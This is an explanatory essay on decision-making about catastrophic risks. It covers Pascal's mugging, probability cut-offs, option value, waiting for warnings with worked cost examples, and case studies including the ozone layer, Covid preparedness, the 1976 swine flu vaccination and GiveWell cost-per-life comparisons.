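Officials could reasonably ignore the asteroid 2024 YR4 if its chance of hitting Earth were one in a trillion. It is harder to say whether they could ignore the same chance of a vastly worse disaster. If risks are judged by expected loss, a large enough disaster can offset any probability above zero, however small.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a large reward tomorrow. When Pascal doesn't believe him, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers a vast number of extra days of happy life. If Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise a thousand quadrillion days. The expected gain is a thousand happy days, which is worth far more than a wallet. Whatever probability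 Pascal chooses, the mugger can name a bigger reward.

Pascal could apply Hansson's test of alternative effects and consider that the mugger might reward only people who refuse to pay. But with stakes this large, the two possibilities cancel out only if they are almost exactly equally likely. If Pascal thinks the mugger is even slightly more likely to reward payment, that difference is multiplied by a thousand quadrillion days, and he should still hand over the wallet.

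Another reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. A stranger who offers £10 may well have it, but one who offers £10 billion almost certainly doesn't. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. This reply works well against muggers, who have an obvious reason to exaggerate, but it is less convincing for physical disasters, because a higher death toll doesn't in itself make a disaster less likely.

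### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The simplest solution is to treat every probability below some level as zero. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon, a French naturalist, suggested 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and he thought such men hardly worried about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed a cut-off for himself of about one in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller. It is hard to see what evidence could show which is right.

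A low cut-off like Monton's would justify ignoring most muggers, but any cut-off causes problems when risks add up. About 100,000 airliners take off every day. If safety officials followed Buffon and ignored a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash on each flight, there would be about five crashes a day. Derek Parfit made a similar point in 1984 about engineers who ignore tiny chances that nuclear reactor parts will fail.

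The result can also depend on how people describe a danger. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 5,000 chance of collapsing this year, which is above Buffon's cut-off. If an engineer divides the dam into ten sections and gives each a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing first, each of those chances is below the cut-off. A town that applied the cut-off to each section separately would disregard the risk, although the dam is just as likely to collapse as before.

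Supporters can reply that officials should apply the cut-off to the total risk from a whole policy, so that all the flights or all the sections count together. This helps, but they must then decide what to include in the total. A flight could be grouped with the airline's other flights that year or with every flight in the history of aviation, and almost any risk will exceed the cut-off if the total covers enough activity.

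A sharp probability cut-off is also odd because a disaster just above it could justify enormous spending, while the same disaster just below it would not justify accepting even free protection.

### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every possible rule has an unattractive consequence. If they are right, philosophers can't avoid all such difficulties by finding a better rule.

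In their example, a dying woman receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. She would be foolish to refuse such a small risk for ten times as much life. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 per cent of the previous probability, and continues on the same terms. After 50,000 exchanges, she has a ticket for a number of years that would take several pages of zeros to write out, but the chance that it will pay is less than one in a billion trillion, so she will almost certainly die that night.

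She can respond in three ways.

- She can accept every exchange. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, because she gives up a certain good for almost no chance of an enormous one.
- She can refuse at some point. They call this timid, because she then turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny reduction in her chance of winning.
- She can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. Her preferences would then go round in a circle.

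Anyone with a probability cut-off is timid in this sense, since they will refuse the exchange that takes the probability below it. So is anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Most people probably find timidity the least bad of the three options, but it still has drawbacks.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's paper *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes someone with $2,000 to give away. She can pay for bed nets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or fund speculative research with a minute chance of making possible an astronomical number of blissful lives in the far future. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that she should fund the research, however small the chance, if the number of lives is large enough. Wilkinson accepts this view. He agrees that it sounds wrong, but he thinks that denying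 it leads to something worse.

One of his arguments concerns uncertainty about the past. The donor doesn't know how good or bad life was in ancient India, so she doesn't know how good the history of the world is as a whole. If she is uncertain enough about this, the research can give her a better chance than the bed nets of reaching any given total. It would then be very hard to justify choosing the bed nets. But if she rejects fanaticism and learned exactly how good life was in ancient India, she would choose the bed nets, whatever the answer was. She would therefore be funding the research while knowing that any answer about ancient India would change her mind, even though neither donation affects what happened there.

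This is a strange way to make decisions, but it may be less strange than letting a malaria patient die for the sake of a one-in-a-trillion chance. Wilkinson's argument also concerns how to compare outcomes once their probabilities are known. It doesn't help us find out whether the chance is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion, so a donor who accepted his view could still reasonably distrust the figures in a fundraising appeal.

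### Weitzman and Nordhaus on climate change

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in a real risk, climate change. Climate scientists can't say exactly how much the Earth will warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Most estimates are moderate, but extreme warming is hard to rule out. Weitzman showed that, under some standard economic assumptions, the expected loss from climate change can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

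How likely a catastrophe must be before it counts depends on how quickly the probability falls as the outcomes get worse. Suppose each possible climate in a series is three times as damaging as the last. If each is also a tenth as likely as the last, it adds three-tenths as much to the expected loss, and the total stays small. If each is half as likely, it adds one and a half times as much, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call the second pattern a "fat tail". In Weitzman's model, the damage can grow without limit because each further loss hurts people more as their consumption approaches zero.

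Taken literally, this means people should give up nearly everything they have to reduce the danger. Weitzman didn't recommend that, because he thought the loss had to have some finite limit, but he also thought the answer would depend heavily on where economists set that limit. He mainly criticized the false precision of studies that calculated the best climate policy but gave little weight to extreme outcomes.

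William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid even the smallest chance of losing all their consumption. Nobody behaves like this. Societies accept a tiny risk from large asteroids, for example, without spending their entire income on telescopes and rockets. When Nordhaus tried extreme assumptions in his own model of the economy and the climate, he found that a catastrophe required several things to go wrong together, including very strong warming, very severe damage and a failure by governments to cut emissions as the danger became clear.

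Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss is a sign of a bad assumption, but his reply doesn't refute Weitzman's more modest point. Even with a finite limit on losses, a catastrophe with a probability of a few per cent can account for most of the expected loss, and a study that considers only the most likely amount of warming will miss it.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities also have a practical problem, which is that calculations contain mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider what people should believe when a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

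chance of disaster = (chance the reasoning is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance the reasoning is flawed × chance of disaster if it is)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's reasoning is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The chance of both a flaw and a disaster is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure of 1 in a billion. Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would hardly change the overall probability, so experts would do better to check the reasoning.

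Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because, although their arithmetic may have been perfect, they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Ord and his colleagues argue that a single safety argument for the LHC can rarely justify putting the chance of catastrophe as low as one in a billion, however small a probability the argument produces. They don't claim that the collider was dangerous, since it may be safe even if an argument for its safety is flawed. But separate arguments can together justify a lower figure than any one of them. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance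 that both are flawed is one in a million. This is a good reason for physicists to rely on both the theory of black holes and the long record of cosmic rays.

The same doubt applies to people who want to act on tiny probabilities. Someone who claims that a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the world can't have measured it, and a small error in the reasoning could mean that the true figure is zero or a thousand times higher. An estimate of 1 per cent is less sensitive to such errors. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is a mistake and the real danger is nil, it falls only to 0.999 per cent. Larger errors can still make it badly wrong, as the dispute over AI forecasts shows.

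### One per cent and one in a trillion

A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off and ten times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. The dying woman could be timid enough to reject nearly all the devil's offers and still refuse to board an aircraft with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing. Taking such a risk seriously therefore doesn't require settling the argument between Wilkinson and his critics.

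A catastrophe doesn't have to be astronomically large to have a high expected toll. A 1 per cent chance of an event that kills a billion people has an expected toll of 10 million. A one-in-a-trillion risk would have to threaten 10 billion billion people to have the same expected toll, which is tens of millions of times as many as have ever lived. Anyone who wants to act on the one-in-a-trillion risk has to count enormous numbers of possible future people and trust a probability that nobody can check.

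The case for a precaution depends on how much it reduces the danger, so even a 1 per cent danger can involve tiny probabilities if the precaution would hardly reduce it. If Shulman and Thornley's programme reduced the chance of a global catastrophe by only one in a trillion, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, and there would be no need to consider Pascalian worries about tiny probabilities. A single taxpayer's share makes far less difference than the whole programme, but this is also true of a taxpayer's share of a flood wall.

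Sceptics can still argue that there is no good evidence for a figure of 1 per cent, or that a proposed remedy costs too much. But they can't reasonably dismiss the danger by comparing it to Pascal's mugging, because the mugger's offer is absurd only when the chance that he will keep his promise is far smaller than any that people act on in ordinary life.

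## Whether it is safe to wait for a warning

A danger can be likely enough to take seriously without requiring action today. When astronomers estimated a 3.1 per cent chance of an asteroid impact, they could wait a few more nights because better measurements were coming and a mission could be put off for years. We rarely know so clearly when better evidence will arrive or how long we can safely wait. A patient who waits a month to see whether a suspicious mole grows may avoid an operation, or she may lose the month in which surgery would have cured her. People who want to act at once and people who want to wait may agree about how likely a catastrophe is, but they disagree about whether a clear sign would come while there was still time to act.

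### The value of not deciding yet

Suppose a government owns a forest that it could clear for farmland but that nobody could ever restore. The farmland would earn £60 million this decade and £60 million in the next. If left standing, the forest would earn £10 million this decade. By the next, biologists will know whether its plants contain valuable drugs. There is a 40 per cent chance that they do, which would make the forest worth £200 million, and a 60 per cent chance that they don't, which would make it worth £20 million.

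| Choice | This decade | Next decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | £60m | £60m | £120m |
| Commit to keeping it for good | £10m | £92m | £102m |
| Keep it now and decide when the biologists report | £10m | £116m | £126m |

The option in the third row is the best of the three because the government keeps the forest if it contains drugs and clears it if it doesn't. An analyst who compared only the first two rows would recommend clearing the forest. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the increase in expected benefits from waiting, which here is £6 million.

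*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect, meaning that people who expect to know more later should make choices today that are easier to reverse. The effect doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about the average outcome. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), subjects' choices strongly supported the effect.

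Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that nobody gains by postponing a decision if they will know no more afterwards. If no biologist is going to study the forest, keeping it is worth £102 million, which is less than clearing it is worth, so the government should clear it. Anyone who argues for waiting therefore has to explain what we would learn in the meantime.

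### Permanent damage and permanent costs

In the forest example, only clearing is irreversible, so waiting protects the forest. But Fisher also shows that the same mathematics applies to a firm deciding whether to build a factory when the price of its product might rise or fall. The firm can't recover the money once it has built the factory, so it may do better to wait until it knows the price. Money spent on precautions often can't be recovered either. For example, a village can't get its money back for a sea wall it turns out not to need.

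*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two problems in deciding when to act on pollution. If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke, it can't recover the money if the smoke proves harmless. If it doesn't install the equipment, the smoke may permanently damage lakes and forests. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits ignores that the expense is permanent and that the damage may be. The first omission makes acting now look better than it is, and the second makes it look worse.

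In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can pay once to end a form of pollution for good. The harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down unpredictably. Without this uncertainty, the government should act as soon as the benefits equal the cost. With it, the government should wait until the harm is greater by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no overall trend,

γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²)

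where *r* is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates in a year. If *r* is 4 per cent and σ is 20 per cent, γ is 2, so the benefits should be twice the cost before the government acts. If σ is 40 per cent, they should be almost four times the cost. More uncertainty is then a reason to wait longer, which may surprise people who think of uncertainty as a reason for precaution. However, the officials in this model always know how much harm the pollution is doing, and the harm never jumps. That is a reasonable picture of some kinds of pollution but a poor one of an escaped germ.

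Giving up a technology can also be hard to reverse. If a country abandons nuclear power for thirty years, its nuclear engineers will have retired, and deaths caused by delaying a good medicine are as permanent as deaths caused by approving a bad one. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The word can also refer to a loss of flexibility or the loss of something unique. It is probably more useful to ask how much time, money and effort it would take to correct a mistake. By that measure, human extinction is the worst case, because nobody would be left to correct it. A two-year ban that expires unless the legislature renews it is fairly easy to correct, although some of the harm it causes will be permanent.

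There is little evidence about how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, 158 people valued the chance to learn more for a year before committing their money at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for cleaner water, so they preferred to keep their money until they knew more. In Sardinia, by contrast, people who heard that scientists might learn more about a wetland would pay extra for cautious plans that avoided irreversible effects.

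### Expecting to learn more

The government can leave the whole forest standing until the biologists report, but people use many pollutants both now and later, and the harm builds up. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask whether people should use less of such a substance today if they expect scientists to learn more about it. They compare two economies that face the same risk over two periods. In only one of them will scientists learn more before the second period.

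The prospect of better knowledge gives people a reason to wait and a reason to act early. They will be able to use the substance freely if it proves safe and cut back if it doesn't, so on average they will be better off later and have less need to make sacrifices now. Gollier and colleagues call waiting "learn then act". But the future also becomes less predictable, because people will respond strongly to whatever scientists find, and bad news is worse for those who have already used a lot of the substance. This favors cutting back early, or "act then learn".

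Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences. Risk aversion is how much they dislike uncertain outcomes, and prudence is how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of learning favours early restraint only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In one common family of preferences, this depends on how much an extra pound is worth to someone whose consumption has doubled. If it is worth half as much as before, expecting to learn more makes no difference. If it is worth more than half, people should cut back now, and if it is worth less than half, they should use more now. Economists' estimates range from less than half to more than half.

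The case for restraint is stronger if people can't remove the substance once they have used it. In one simulation with preferences that favour restraint, early use fell from 10 units to 4 when expected learning rose from none to the maximum tested. When people also could not remove the substance, early use fell below 2. But with preferences that favour early use, expected learning and the inability to remove the substance had opposing effects, and more learning sometimes raised early use and sometimes lowered it.

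In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply that Henry's effect holds more widely, because the condition about prudence guarantees the effect but the effect can still occur when the condition fails. The disagreement seems smaller than the two papers suggest. Gollier and colleagues want a condition under which every possible improvement in knowledge would favour restraint, while a government needs to know only about the improvement it expects. In either case, the claim that we will know more in ten years doesn't by itself support acting or waiting.

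### How reliable the warning has to be

In these models, new information arrives at a set time. But a catastrophe may come without warning, so the decision whether to wait depends heavily on how likely a warning is.

Suppose a danger has a 2 per cent chance of being real and would cost £1,000 billion if it were. Acting now costs £10 billion and prevents 80 per cent of the loss, which leaves a 2 per cent chance of losing £200 billion. The expected cost of acting now is therefore £10 billion + £4 billion = £14 billion, compared with £20 billion for never acting.

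The alternative is to wait and act only after a warning. Let *w* be the probability that a real danger gives a usable warning. Late action costs 15, because people have to hurry, but it works just as well. A real danger then costs 15 + 200 = 215 if the warning comes and 1,000 if it doesn't, so

expected cost of waiting = 0.02 × [215*w* + 1,000(1 − *w*)] = 20 − 15.7*w*

This is less than 14 only if *w* is more than about 0.38, so people should wait if they expect a warning at least two times in five.

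So far the example leaves out false alarms. If a harmless situation also triggers late action 20 per cent of the time, that adds 0.98 × 0.2 × 15 = 2.94 to the cost of waiting, and the threshold rises to about 0.57. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time from the original version.

| Change | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting wins if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
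| None | 14 | 20 − 15.7*w* | 0.38 |
| 20% of harmless situations trigger late action | 14 | 22.94 − 15.7*w* | 0.57 |
| Late action removes only 40% of the loss | 14 | 20 − 7.7*w* | 0.78 |
| Half the cost of early action comes back if the danger proves false | 9.1 | 20 − 15.7*w* | 0.69 |
| The danger has a 10% chance of being real | 30 | 100 − 78.5*w* | 0.89 |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | 12 | 10 − 7.85*w* | Any value |

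When the danger is 1 per cent likely, acting early costs more than ignoring the danger, so waiting is better even with no chance of a warning. At 10 per cent, waiting makes sense only if a warning is almost certain. If late action removes only 40 per cent of the loss and false alarms are as common as in the second row, the threshold rises above 1, so no warning could be reliable enough.

A warning is usable only if someone notices it, the people in charge believe it, and they act in time. If the chances of these three steps are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, *w* is about 0.5. That justifies waiting with the figures in the first row of the table, but not with those in the second. Better monitoring or a faster response can raise *w*. In this example, an increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would be worth about 3 to people who have decided to wait.

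### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, though nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual ozone loss of over 16 per cent, but by 1984 it expected only 2 to 4 per cent. A reasonable person waiting for evidence might have concluded that the problem was going away.

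In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third in roughly a decade. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

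Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, calls the ozone case the most prominent of the rare cases in which governments imposed strict rules while the risks were "entirely theoretical". He argues that American regulators have usually reacted to harm after it occurred. His description of the ozone case goes slightly too far, because everyone at the negotiations knew about the Antarctic hole, though not what had caused it. Some scientists blamed chlorine, and others blamed unusual winds or the cycle of solar activity. Researchers were flying instruments through the hole in the weeks before governments signed, and they announced their evidence implicating chlorine two weeks after the signing. Nobody had yet established that ozone was also declining over populated regions. An international panel of scientists reported that decline in March 1988.

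The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol controls. In a 2009 simulation by NASA scientists and others, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if governments had done nothing.

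Waiting for proof of harm to people would have prolonged the damage to the ozone layer, because the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for fifty to a hundred years. Even with the Montreal Protocol, scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. In the terms of the worked example, late action would have removed much less of the loss.

Governments also made the protocol easy to change. They began by agreeing to cut CFCs by half and to review the science at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, they decided in 1990 to end the use of CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. If chlorine had turned out to be harmless, they could have relaxed the rules after spending only part of what a full phase-out would cost. This was a favourable case, though, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs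 and were able to develop substitutes. Some of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a "very real threat" from a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person a year in most countries.

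That comes to between $8 billion and $15 billion a year for the whole world, while 5 per cent of the world's output was over $4 trillion. Even at the higher price, and without counting deaths, preparation would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about 0.35 percentage points. If pandemics this bad strike once a century, it would have to prevent about one in three to break even. If each death counted as a loss of even $100,000, it would have to prevent fewer than one in six.

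The first known Covid patients fell ill about three months later. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and the world economy shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020. The pandemic was less severe than the board's scenario, but Covid was the kind of disease the board had described.

Governments had received plenty of warnings. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least eleven high-level panels and commissions recommended ways to prepare, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many countries did little until March. The problem was mostly that governments didn't believe the warnings or didn't act on them, which people can easily overlook when they estimate *w*.

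Some countries had learned from a smaller outbreak. After MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country made it possible to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By the end of 2020 it had recorded about 900 Covid deaths, while Britain, with a somewhat larger population, had recorded more than 70,000. Preparation can't explain the whole difference, because the two countries differed in many other ways. In an international ranking of preparedness published in October 2019, the United States came first and Britain second, and both then suffered badly. The board may have been right about the danger but too confident that a known sum of money would buy protection from it.

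### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In 1976, the American government did act early. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. By the time officials suspended it on 16 December, about 45 million people had received the vaccine.

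The pandemic never came, and the virus had apparently not spread beyond Fort Dix. But the vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in total. Around thirty vaccinated patients with the syndrome died, although some of them would probably have fallen ill anyway. The government later paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

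The decision was defensible on the evidence available in March. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent. The pandemic of 1918 killed about 675,000 Americans. Even a 2 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of 2,000, far more than the vaccine's.

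However, officials decided to make the vaccine and to inject it in a single decision, when they could have made two. Making it took months, so they had good reason to start in the spring. But by October there had been no further outbreak, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. If they had stored the vaccine until a second outbreak appeared, they would have lost most of the $135 million but harmed hardly anyone. Storing it was also risky, because flu spreads quickly and vaccinating a whole country takes months, and some officials argued for immediate vaccination for this reason. By the autumn, though, the case for storing the vaccine looked much stronger than it had in March.

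### How common are false alarms?

The swine flu programme is one of four cases that the European Environment Agency accepted as false alarms in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2013. For that volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which critics claimed that regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real. The other three false alarms were the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease in the American South. In each of the remaining 84 cases, they found that the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, regulators had never acted on the alarm, or the critics had defined the risk too narrowly. They concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to avoid precaution.

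The agency had included this review partly because of criticism of its first volume, published in 2001. In almost all of that volume's cases, people had ignored warnings about dangers that turned out to be real. Anyone who studies only such cases will conclude that warnings deserve more attention.

The 2013 review has a similar weakness. Its 88 cases came from lists that other writers had compiled, often to argue against regulation, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautions prove unnecessary. Cases that scientists haven't settled also don't count as false alarms, and after a ban, companies and researchers have less reason to settle them. Jonathan Wiener and other scholars compared how strict precaution was in Europe and America, using a random sample of 100 from a list of nearly 3,000 risks to avoid a biased selection. They did not measure how often alarms were false.

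A government could not decide whether to act from the rate alone, even if the rate were reliable. In the worked example, early action is unnecessary 98 times in 100 because the danger is not real, yet it leads to an average loss of 14, compared with 20 for never acting.

### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

If no disaster follows a precaution, either the precaution worked or there was never any danger. Suppose people in the worked example act now, and their action prevents 80 per cent of the disasters that would otherwise occur. They then have a 99.6 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. If they see none, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 2 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If they had done nothing, and a real danger was certain to cause a disaster, the absence of a disaster would prove that there was no danger.

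The millennium bug is a well-known example. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers feared the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people decided the engineers had exaggerated. They could point to Italy, which had spent much less and had few serious problems. The engineers could reply that Italy depended less on computers and used software that others had already repaired. The engineers were surely right that some systems would have failed without repairs, but it is hard to say how many of the repairs were worth the money.

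One way to tell a successful precaution from a false alarm is to look at places that didn't take the precaution. In 1976 most Americans and nearly everyone abroad went without the swine flu vaccine, and the virus didn't spread among them either, so the vaccine can't have been what prevented a pandemic. Scientists had no second Earth with unlimited CFCs for comparison, but they had measured chlorine and ozone loss together and could calculate what more chlorine would have done.

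Politicians get little credit for preventing harm that voters never see. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. An official who prevents a disaster may even lose her budget because none occurred. So it is risky to assume that a government that chooses to wait will prepare in the meantime.

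### Commitments fixed in advance

A government can make waiting less dangerous by deciding beforehand what it will do if it observes particular evidence. The asteroid thresholds are an example. This partly resolves the evidence dilemma, because people who disagree about the danger today may still agree about what would show that it was real. In 1976 Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, wanted his colleagues to consider what evidence should lead them to use the vaccine rather than store it. They never settled on an answer, and the programme went ahead.

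The trigger for acting has to leave enough time for the response to work. If infections double every week and a lockdown takes three weeks to slow them, officials who can cope with at most 8,000 new cases a week must act when there are 1,000. Most people will think the lockdown excessive at that point, so waiting until everyone is convinced will often mean acting too late.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how waiting for a set threshold can delay aid or prevent it. Investors who bought the bonds in 2017 agreed to lose money if a serious epidemic struck, and the bank would pass that money to poor countries. For Ebola, the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020 killed more than 2,200 people, but almost all the deaths were in that country, so the bonds paid nothing. For Covid, the rules required twelve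 weeks to pass after the outbreak began. The bonds eventually paid about $196 million, but the outbreak met the conditions only at the end of March 2020, when the virus had reached nearly every country.

Even if the trigger comes in time, the people who promised to act may break their promise, because it is much easier to promise a response to an event that may never happen than to carry it out. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". A year later, a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, found little support and did not carry them out. His threat had some effect, because Syria agreed to give up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. But Syrian government forces used nerve gas again in 2017.

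Competition makes such promises harder to keep. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or against global pollution. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim about the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual work people can. If two developers are racing for a prize that goes nearly all to the winner, and a disaster would ruin both no matter who caused it, then the disaster counts equally against going ahead and against waiting, so its size doesn't affect either developer's decision. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster along the way would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be just as large afterwards.

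If he is right, developers in this case could get a clear, early warning and still be unable to use it. But the risk of disaster cancels out of a developer's decision only if it is the same whichever developer goes first. A developer that believes a delay would make the technology safer, or that its rival would also stop, has a reason to wait. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back if they can agree before the race starts and the expected harm exceeds the advantage of coming first. Once the race has started, Tan would make developers legally liable for unsafe releases and require the winner to share the gains, so that a developer would lose less by stopping after a warning.

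## Whether attention to catastrophe takes from present harms

Preventing a catastrophe may not be the best use of the next pound, even if the catastrophe is likely enough to count and unlikely to give a usable warning. Suppose a mother has good reason to buy a £20 smoke alarm, but her daughter needs a £20 inhaler. If the mother has only £20, she should buy the inhaler. If she has £40 and would otherwise have spent the other £20 on a takeaway, she can buy both, and the alarm takes nothing from her daughter. We can't say that work on catastrophes comes at the expense of people suffering now unless we know where the same resources would otherwise have gone.

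Preventing catastrophes might compete with present harms for money but not for public attention, or the other way round, because money, attention and political time are limited in different ways. A pound spent on preventing a catastrophe cannot be spent again on a present harm. Attention is less fixed, since a news report about a house fire may lead people to check their wiring as well as their alarms. A parliament has limited days for debate, but a single law can deal with several dangers.

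### What $100 million can buy

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. For money it directed in 2022–2024, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* implies a similar figure of about $5,000, since GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expects to save about 86,000 lives. The true cost is probably a little lower, because the 86,000 leaves out lives saved by grants that weren't mainly meant to prevent deaths.

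At $5,000 a life, $100 million saves 20,000 people. To save as many in expectation, a $100 million project that guards against an event killing 5 billion people would have to cut the chance of that event by 20,000 ÷ 5 billion, or 4 in a million. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would achieve less than this per $100 million. Each $100 million would save 1,250 lives in expectation if the programme cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, their cautious figure, and 6,250 if it cut the risk by 0.5 points, their preferred estimate.

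| Use of $100 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Health programmes that GiveWell funds | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| Catastrophe programme, preferred estimate | 6,250 | $16,000 |
| Catastrophe programme, cautious estimate | 1,250 | $80,000 |
| The same, counting only American lives | 45 | $2.2 million |
| An American safety rule that only just passes at $14.2 million a life | 7 | $14.2 million |

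The programme can therefore easily pass a rich country's cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than the best health programmes. The test measures what Americans would pay for their own safety, not whether the money would save more people in Nigeria. Counting years of life instead of lives would probably favour the health programmes even more, because malaria mostly kills children under five.

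None of these figures is precise. GiveWell (2017) says its estimates rely on limited data and educated guesses, and it doesn't take them literally. In 2011 it found errors in another source's published estimate that had put the figure off by a factor of about 100. But researchers have tested nets and vitamin supplements in many studies, while nobody can run a trial of preventing nuclear war. If GiveWell were ten times too optimistic, $100 million would save 2,000 people, which is still more than the programme would save on the cautious estimate but fewer than on the preferred one.

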